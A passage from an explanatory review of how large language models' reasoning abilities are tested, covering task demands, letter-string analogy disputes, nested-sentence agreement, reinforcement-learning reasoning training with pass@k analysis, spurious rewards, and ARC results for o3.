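| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 |

GPT-4 and Llama must have depended almost entirely on the familiar words. o1-preview's score fell further, to 37.3 percent, when the researchers used random strings of letters instead of words like "attack" and "feast". Those words have misleading associations that could confuse people too, but random strings have none, so the loss of helpful words must also have lowered the score. A person given either version would probably translate the strange words back into something familiar or draw a diagram, and the older models did nothing that worked as well.

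The result for o1-preview is more mixed. Its score fell by nearly half when the words changed, so it too relied on them. Yet it solved hundreds of problems whose wording gave no hint that they were about blocks, which is hard to explain as recall. It was also much weaker on longer problems, solving only 23.6 percent of those that needed at least 20 moves, even with the ordinary names.

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on harder planning problems from a competition for planning software. When the problems used ordinary names, GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names still lowered the scores of all three models, but by less than in earlier studies.

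## How test conditions can hide an ability

The researchers in the previous section mostly treated a drop in accuracy as a sign that a model lacked a general method. But a model can also fail because the test requires something besides the ability it is meant to measure. Developmental psychologists call such a requirement a task demand. A young child may know the answer but fail because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember.

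In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) apply this idea to language models and distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the sums into word problems changes its task demands, because the solver must also understand a story.

Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the ability. They consider it a bias, because psychologists routinely look for other causes when a person fails. The opposite mistake is to attribute every failure to other causes. As with Firestone's babies and chimpanzees, such an explanation counts only if the model succeeds once researchers remove the demand blamed for the failure, without teaching it the ability.

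### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A researcher can test whether a model knows a rule of grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared these methods on six models, three from OpenAI and three from Google.

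For example, a researcher can feed a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word. Or the researcher can quote these words to the model and ask which word will probably come next. If the model handled the question perfectly, each word would have the same probability with both methods.

Hu and Levy compared the probabilities that language models assign to sentences with the models' answers to questions about those sentences, and found that the two often differed. One experiment tested whether the models preferred "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview", and another whether they preferred "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied". With a few exceptions, the models scored best when Hu and Levy read the probabilities directly. They tried only three ways of asking and gave no examples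 in the prompt, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Even so, a model's wrong answer to a question about a sentence is weak evidence that it lacks the grammar.

The test method affected a dispute about GPT-3's grasp of grammar. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 directly whether sentences were grammatical, and found low accuracy and a tendency to answer yes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a later study that put the same sentences into matched pairs and compared the probabilities that language models assigned to them. On most of the constructions, the models assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability almost every time. The exception was sentences with one clause in the middle of another, on which people also do little better than chance.

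Dentella and colleagues objected that nobody can measure such probabilities in people, and that people judge whether a sentence is correct on its own, without comparing it with another. These are good reasons not to call the models' knowledge of grammar human-like. But if two sentences differ only in the form of a verb, a model that consistently gives the correct one a higher probability must have learned something about that verb form.

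Outsiders can use this method only if a company lets them see the probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed most of this access for one of its models.

### Small models and demanding formats

Hu and Frank expected task demands to hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, as they hurt younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on four abilities, each in two formats.

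| Ability | More demanding format | Less demanding format |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies between rows of digits | Write the missing digits | Choose from a list |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer | Choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about the next word | Read the word's probability |
| Grammaticality | Say which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

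"Reflective reasoning" here means solving problems where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. For example, a chair and a coat together cost \$13, and the chair costs \$10 more than the coat. The coat costs \$1.50, although \$3 is the tempting answer.

The models generally did worse in the more demanding formats, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. For reflective reasoning, this narrowing could have been due to chance. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. The less demanding format revealed its ability at analogies and word prediction earlier in training. The size or amount of training at which an ability seems to "emerge" therefore depends partly on how researchers test for it.

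Part of the pattern may be an effect of guessing. Hu and Frank measured the gap for analogies and reflective reasoning as a difference in log odds,

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{c}{1-c} - \ln\frac{w}{1-w},$$

where $c$ is the share of problems on which the model chooses correctly and $w$ the share on which it writes the correct answer. A model that knows nothing will still choose correctly between two options half of the time, but it will almost never write the right answer. If $c$ is 0.5 and $w$ is 0.01, the gap is 4.6. For a capable model with $c$ at 0.9 and $w$ at 0.8, it is only 0.8. So the gap can shrink as models improve even if the weak model had no hidden ability at all.

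The results for grammaticality and word prediction do not have this problem, because guessing would help equally in both formats. They are better evidence that task demands hide more ability in small models than in larger ones, although the effect for grammaticality was only just statistically significant.

On problems like the one about the coat, the small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting wrong one, but they gave much higher probabilities to other, stranger answers. A test that offers only the right answer and the tempting one is less demanding, but here it is misleading, because it counts such a model as correct even though the model would hardly ever have written the right answer.

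Choosing an answer can also be a different task from finding one. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) presents a benchmark of word and general-knowledge puzzles, including 69 that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 never solved but OpenAI's o1 did. When R1 was shown a right and a wrong answer to each of these, it picked the right one 96 percent of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to generate the answers. But people also find it much easier to check the solution to a word puzzle than to think of it. Such a puzzle mainly tests whether the solver can find the solution, so having to find it is not an extra demand.

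### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" has to agree with "keys". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences like this by comparing the probabilities of the singular and plural verbs. Without the words "near the cabinet", the models made almost no mistakes on "holds". With a three-word phrase like that added, they chose the wrong form more than half the time when "man" was singular and the nouns on either side were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets".

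People had done better than chance on similar sentences in an earlier experiment. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers had a shortcoming in processing nested structure.

The earlier experiment did not ask the models questions, but it gave people instructions, examples and feedback while giving the models only the beginning of each sentence. Andrew Lampinen therefore gave two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla model a few example sentences before each test. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples, the version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and the version with 70 billion did better than people on almost all the sentence structures tested. Both improved further with eight examples.

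Chinchilla's size is unlikely on its own to explain why it did better than GPT-2, because GPT-3 is larger than both and, as Millière notes, did no better than chance on the hard sentences without examples. Two examples are also unlikely to have taught Chinchilla the grammar of nested clauses. They more likely made it clear what kind of text to continue. The original comparison was between people who had practised the task and models that had not. Lampinen reanalysed the human data and found that people seemed to be close to chance the first few times they met the hardest sentences, even after their training.

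This result does not mean that the models process the sentences as people do. Lappin suggests that the models' advantage comes partly from better access to earlier words, whereas people have limited memory.

Other failures on nested sentences seem to reflect a missing ability. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes a recurrent network, an older type that reads one word at a time, in which a small group of units tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. While these units were tracking the outer subject, none were available for a second distant subject inside the nested clause. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would fail on sentences with two such subjects, and it did. Millière and Rathkopf would not excuse this failure. They count a demand as a real obstacle only when the failure comes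 from different parts of the system than its successes do, and here the same units were responsible for both.

### The letter-string dispute

In a letter-string analogy, one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say i j k l should become i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave problems like this to GPT-3 and 57 students. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) report in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 appeared to have an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy.

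Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 was reciting its training data. In *Response* (2023), they shuffled the alphabet and put the new order in the prompt. The shuffled alphabet included the sequence k w b f z t and, later, q a h v g m.

In one problem with this alphabet, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. The first three letters stay the same, and the last changes from v to m, which is two places later in the new order. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is k w b t.

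GPT-3 did worse with the shuffled alphabet. Early in 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell confirmed this drop in performance for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 136 people in their study did significantly better than any of the models, as *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled problems also require counting. To solve the example, a model has to work out the positions of v, m and f in an unfamiliar list, and language models count badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, which should do well if counting was the obstacle. It usually wrote a program to look up the positions, without being told to. In the example, the program returned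 15 for v and 17 for m (counting from zero), and GPT-4 inferred that the last letter moves two places.

By Webb and colleagues' count, GPT-4 with the tool solved 40 of 60 problems in which letters were one place apart and 30 of 60 in which they were two places apart. Its scores did not differ significantly from those of 196 people. GPT-4 without the tool did much worse. Hodel and West's problems might have been in GPT-4's training data, so Webb and colleagues also tried a new alphabet and got nearly identical results.

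GPT-4's errors also fit this explanation. In ten of the problems, it had to extend a string by a letter two places further on. It solved the one problem in which it used a program to measure the gap. In the other nine, it assumed a gap of one place without using the program, and got the answer wrong.

However, Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without the tool to give only the answer, while the version with the tool typically wrote out its steps as well as running programs. Writing out steps can raise scores a great deal by itself, so the experiment does not show that counting was the main obstacle. A cleaner test would number the letters in the prompt and still ask for only the answer.

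This matters less for whether GPT-4 could solve such analogies at all. Neither the tool nor the instructions included the rule connecting the strings, and GPT-4 still found it in more than half of the problems.

In November 2024, Lewis and Mitchell followed up with more alphabets and 263 people. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people were right 75 percent of the time, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. On the hardest, people were right 26 percent of the time and GPT-4 20 percent. When asked directly, the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. The simplest problems involve moves of only one place, so it is less likely that trouble with counting explains all of the models' errors. But solving an analogy requires locating several letters, so a model could name the next letter correctly when asked and still make mistakes with positions in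 the full problem.

Lewis and Mitchell did not let the models write out steps or use tools, because they were testing the original claim about immediate answers. Their results show that those answers depend heavily on the familiar alphabet. This is compatible with Webb and colleagues' reply, which shows that GPT-4 could do much better under other conditions.

Unlike with nested sentences, examples do not seem to remove this obstacle. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B got worse as more letters changed places, even with a solved example in the prompt.

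### Whether a model's errors can have an excuse

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this kind of defense of language models. Hu and Levy quote his 2023 argument that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". A person who misreads a sentence can go back and get it right, but Katzir holds that more time and resources don't help a language model. Hu and Levy take his reasoning to be that the network and the preceding text completely determine the probabilities of the next word. A network does not get tired or distracted, so on this view its failures must come from a lack of competence.

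Extra time doesn't help a model within a single forward pass, but it does help a model that can write out its steps, as the 2022 experiments showed. Katzir could reply that the model is competent only when it writes out its steps, but "competence" would then mean the score under each set of conditions, and could not explain why the scores differ.

Hu and Levy suggest treating the information in a model's probabilities as its competence, and its answers to questions as its performance. This works well for grammar but less well for problems with several steps, where the right answer may not be probable until the model has written the steps down.

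Millière and Rathkopf describe another kind of case that is hard to fit into Katzir's view. In these cases, one mechanism in a network interferes with another. Researchers trained small networks on the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. When they looked inside, they found that a network could form a general method for such sums while it still held memorized answers to the practice problems. The memorized answers interfered with the method, and the network did well on new sums only after further training had removed them. A test before then would have missed the method.

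The second bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, leads people to dismiss models' successes. A critic might discount GPT-4's letter-string answers because nobody needs a computer program to find a letter in a list. Millière and Rathkopf would reply that the method counts if it is general, and looking up positions works for any alphabet. But the credit GPT-4 deserves also depends on what the test was meant to measure. GPT-4 deserves credit for finding the rule if the test was about analogies, but if it was about keeping track of positions, the program did that for it.

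Another experiment by Lewis and Mitchell shows how test conditions can remain a possible explanation for a model's failure. They gave people and models grids of digits with a blank to fill in. In a grid with the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 _, for example, the answer is 6. In some versions they moved the blank to a random position, and in others they replaced the digits with symbols.

| | Blank at the end (%) | Blank moved (%) | Symbols for digits (%) |
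|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

When asked, GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions, so it had not misunderstood the layout. Moving the blank also does not add the counting that Webb and colleagues blamed for errors on the letter strings. But a blank in the middle may be harder for a language model, because a blank at the end makes the answer the next item in the text, which is what the model learns to predict. The prompt also told the models to give only the answer, as briefly as possible. If these conditions explain the drop, GPT-4's score should return to about 80 percent when it can first copy out the grid with the rows or columns rearranged so that the blank comes last. Lewis and Mitchell did not try this. Unless someone does and the score recovers, the drop remains evidence that GPT-4's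 method was tied to the usual layout.

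## Models trained to reason, and whether the training added the ability

Most of the experiments in the previous two sections changed the test but not the model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model given extra training to reason, and scores in mathematics rose sharply. The training may have taught o1 to reason, or may only have brought out an ability that earlier tests had missed.

### How the training works

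OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports o1's results on the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average. o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each, 83 percent by majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93 percent when OpenAI used a scoring function it had trained to choose among 1,000 attempts. OpenAI wrote that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, but it published few details and hid o1's chains of thought from users.

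In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several models. R1-Zero matters most here because DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked solutions.

The model receives problems with checkable answers and writes 16 solutions to each. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests, and rewards success. The model is also rewarded for marking off its chain of thought from the answer, but nobody grades the steps. The training then makes the tokens in the better solutions more probable and those in the worse ones less probable, and the process repeats with new problems. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million solutions.

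"Better" means better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. If $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, its group-relative advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the baker's problem from the first section and answers 19, 77, 14 and 21. Only 19 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right solution gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The training therefore raises the probability of the right solution strongly and lowers that of each wrong one a little.

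If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the correctness reward does not change the model. A problem that the model never solves therefore contributes nothing directly to training, however many answers the model generates. This is one reason to suspect that the method can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time.

### Longer solutions and higher scores

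R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training, and a vote over 16 attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. DeepSeek also trained R1, which it meant for general use, on examples of readable reasoning, because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in one chain of thought. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same test, so the extra training added little in mathematics.

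R1-Zero's solutions also grew much longer, although it got no reward for length. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suggest that the training favoured longer solutions because they were right more often. The model began to write "wait" more often and to go back over its work. Late in training DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped, which suggests that the old limit had been holding the model back.

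OpenAI likewise found that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose with the amount of training and with the computation it used for each answer. The charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor. According to *o1* (2024), a web page of facts about the model, OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote on launch day that o1 thought for seconds but that the company wanted later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks.

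### Counting successes over many attempts

DeepSeek itself thought that much of the ability was there before this training. It concluded that base models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it. DeepSeek-V3-Base had learned from a lot of mathematics and code, including many written-out solutions, and from some web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. A hidden ability in this base model would therefore be little evidence of one in GPT-3, a 2020 model that had no such material to learn from.

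Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for hidden ability by giving base models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, a researcher samples $n$ solutions, counts the $c$ correct ones, and calculates

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

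The fraction is the share of possible batches of $k$ solutions that contain no correct one. With four solutions, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs, and three of these leave out the correct solution, so pass@2 is 0.5. A benchmark's score is the average pass@k over its problems.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 2 percent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 80 percent of attempts and never solves the second.

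| | Average pass@1 (%) | Average pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 99.4 |
| Trained model | 40 | 50 |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the base model, which has a 2 percent chance of finding each solution on any attempt, almost always finds it at least once in 256 attempts, because its chance of missing every time is $0.98^{256}$, or 0.6 percent.

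Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in practice. They trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) nearly tripled, but by the end of training it could solve about 43 fewer problems within 256 attempts (pass@256). The loss is less certain after short training. Yue and colleagues compared six versions of the training method, and all six more than doubled pass@1. Three left pass@256 on these problems slightly above the base model's, but none raised it by even one point.

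On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by other researchers solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also checked, for only two problems, how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found them typical of what it might write itself. They concluded that the training makes a model find solutions more efficiently without giving it new ones.

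The measure can detect new abilities when training adds them. DeepSeek had trained another small Qwen model to imitate solutions written by R1, a technique called distillation. This model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tried. Small models could therefore have learned more than reinforcement learning taught them in these experiments.

A pass@256 of 69 percent means that people had underestimated the base model in one sense, because a test with a single attempt did not show that it could write so many correct solutions. But the pass@k score depends on an answer key to pick out the right attempt. Someone without the key could take a majority vote, which fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. The base model could produce the solutions without being able to tell which ones were right, and we would not give a person with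 that problem much credit for knowing the answer.

### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is a serious problem when a model has many attempts. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per problem on this exam. Someone who picked a number at random each time would hit the right one at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64.$$

A language model can sometimes reach a right answer by a wrong method, so Yue and colleagues took several precautions. They asked the base model for immediate answers and removed the 12 of 30 problems that it occasionally got right that way. They then read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had solved seven of these. Six cases were clear, and in five of them at least one solution had sound steps. They also found a crossing on programming problems, where a lucky guess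 is very unlikely to pass every test.

Wen and colleagues made the same objection more systematically. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the steps are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on the ordinary measure as the number of attempts grew, but when the steps also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was especially clear on the 2025 exam, which the base model cannot have seen in training.

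This is good evidence that the training improved the model's steps as well as its answers, but it has weaknesses. A smaller language model graded the solutions because there were too many for people to read. Wen and colleagues had it grade each solution several times and checked some of its harder judgements by hand. The grader had learned from R1's solutions, so it may have been more inclined to accept solutions in the style of a trained model. On two easier benchmarks, the base model caught up even when its steps had to be correct. On a fifth benchmark, with many physics problems, the training made no improvement.

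They also explain why rewarding only the answers can improve the steps. Suppose 20 percent of a model's solutions have sound steps, and these reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, while solutions with flawed steps reach it 10 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Solutions with sound steps get an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.26) / 0.44, or about 1.5, and those with flawed steps get about −0.4. The training therefore favours sound steps on average, even though nobody has graded them.

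However, rewarding right answers also reinforces flawed reasoning that happens to produce them. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier practice problems correctly nearly every time, but many of those solutions still contained faulty reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rewarding answers alone.

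### Longer training and combined skills

Other researchers argued that Yue and colleagues had studied models with too little training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer and on more kinds of problem, and it solved some problems that its base model had not. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and ended before the model could explore. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Yang Chen and colleagues reported that their model, AceReason-Nemotron, made statistically significant gains in pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting lead on a programming benchmark.

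So reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, though it often doesn't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the standard method has trouble because the model fails every attempt at the problems that most require new ways of reasoning, so it gets no signal from them. The paper's remedy is a curriculum, a planned order of training problems. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, similarly find that success depends on whether the base model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour.

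*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can get past this obstacle by practising the parts of a problem separately. By the formula $p^k$ from the section on written steps, a base model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time will solve a ten-step problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raised its accuracy per step to 90 percent, it would solve the whole problem 35 percent of the time. It would then solve problems that the base model fails in any practical number of attempts, even though the training had taught it no new kind of step.

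Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. A language model usually gives every text at least a tiny probability, so in some sense the base model can already produce every solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Their claim therefore has to be about a realistic number of attempts, and they chose limits of 128 to 1,024. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it will usually solve it within 1,024 attempts but not within 128, so the choice of limit affects whether the problem counts as within its ability.

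Most of these studies also used models with no more than 32 billion parameters, because the training is expensive. R1-Zero's base model is about twenty times that size, so the results for small models may not apply to it.

### Random and wrong rewards

The strangest evidence that training brings out existing habits comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. The table shows their first reported figures for how much each reward raised the model's score on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

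| What earned the reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the additional problems. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to one type of solution, in which Qwen2.5-Math writes a short computer program in its chain of thought and works out the result without running the program. It did this in 65 percent of its solutions before the training and in more than 90 percent after training with spurious rewards.

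They think random rewards strengthen this habit through clipping, which stops any one update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 in one update, whereas one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. When rewards push probabilities up and down at random, the limit therefore favours whatever the model already does often. This helps only if the model's usual habits are good, which would explain why the same rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

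Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes evidence of contamination. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8 percent. The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and on a benchmark free of contamination only correct rewards brought steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorized answers. If so, the training uncovered hidden recall rather than an ability to reason.

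Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the prompt in these experiments left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, which can lower the model's score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores from official releases and standardized tests, and found that the papers often reported scores for the base models that were too low. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore have come from a model learning to format its answers properly. Formatting had exaggerated the gain on the 2022 coin problem in the same way.

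Contamination and formatting cannot explain everything, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic word problems to train versions of OLMo 2 that its developers had saved at different stages, and compared random rewards with correct ones. The table shows three of these versions.

| Tokens seen by the base model | Starting accuracy (%) | Average gain, correct rewards (points) | Average gain, random rewards (points) |
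|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | not given | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3,896 billion | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion more, from a specially chosen mixture | 13.5 | not given | 26.8 |

The second version at first solved only one problem in 40, but it learned to solve most of them when trained with correct rewards. The first version barely improved with the same rewards, so the second must have already picked up something useful that wasn't reflected in its score. In another comparison, two versions both started at 3.5 percent, and their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5 and 55 percent. Models with the same low score can therefore differ greatly in how well prepared they are to learn from this training. But the models also learn from correct rewards, so these gains don't show that the second version could already solve the problems.

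Random rewards avoid that difficulty, but their effect was unreliable. Four of the third version's eight runs reached between 59 and 77.5 percent, and these four accounted for the average gain. Among twelve versions from this later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. Mao and colleagues often emphasize the best run, but the averages are a fairer guide to what random rewards can do, because picking out the best run requires the answer key.

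In one experiment with random rewards, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23 percent. The model could hardly have learned arithmetic from questions that made no sense, which suggests that the training strengthened a way of responding that the instruction triggered.

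### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined which words the training changes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, this raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then tried to get the same improvement from the base model without changing its parameters.

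If training only made the base model's most likely solutions more likely, sampling differently from the base model should have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues used a method that approximately raises the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power, so that a solution twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. On MATH-500 this achieved 18 percent of the gain from training. On the AIME it did no better than always choosing the most probable next token. The result counts against the simplest version of the idea that training only sharpens what the base model can already do, though part of the failure may come from the sampling method, which also left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition.

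Next they let the base model write, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4 percent of the tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.4 percent, which is 90.5 percent of the gain. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2 percent.

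The word "Alright" contains no information about the problem, so that part of the gain reflects an ability the base model already had. The exact size of that part is uncertain, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6 percent, and the base model's own score varied by about two points between runs. The borrowed tokens are weaker evidence than the figure of 4 percent suggests. The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the base model received roughly 250 corrections in each, all at places where it would probably have written something else. A weak chess player would also play better with a grandmaster's advice on one move in twenty-five, but that improvement would not show that the player already had the skill.

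Simple rules could not replace the borrowed tokens either. Most of these tokens were ordinary words, not signs of reflection such as "wait". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. The trained model seems to have learned when to stop and check, and a rule that ignores what the base model has just written cannot provide that.

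They also repeated the comparison over many attempts.

| | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@128 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

In the first two rows, the trained model's lead disappears by 256 attempts, which reproduces the finding of Yue and colleagues. But the combination solved more problems than the trained model, so the trained model's choices were more useful than its own pass@256 suggests. The trained model begins nearly all its solutions in much the same way, which may keep it from solving some problems that its better choices would otherwise let it solve. The combination's lead over the base model, about six points, could still be due to chance. If a larger test confirmed that lead, reinforcement learning would have added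 something that 256 attempts by the base model do not provide, even though the usual comparison finds no gain here.

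## The dispute over puzzle tests, from late 2024 to 2026

Reasoning models scored high in mathematics, but it was unclear how much this depended on problems they had seen in training. Researchers therefore tested them on puzzles that require no outside knowledge. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 did well on a set of puzzles designed so that memorization would not help. Six months later, researchers at Apple reported that similar models failed completely on larger versions of simple puzzles, but critics attributed the failures to the test.

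### ARC and o3

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. A rule might be to remove the top and bottom objects. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The rules use only ideas that Chollet considers close to innate in people, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, one digit for each colour.

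GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles and GPT-4o about 5 percent. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written for ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that o3 solved 75.7 percent of 100 unpublished puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5 percent with 1,024. o3 averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both cases, so the higher score came from more attempts, not longer ones.

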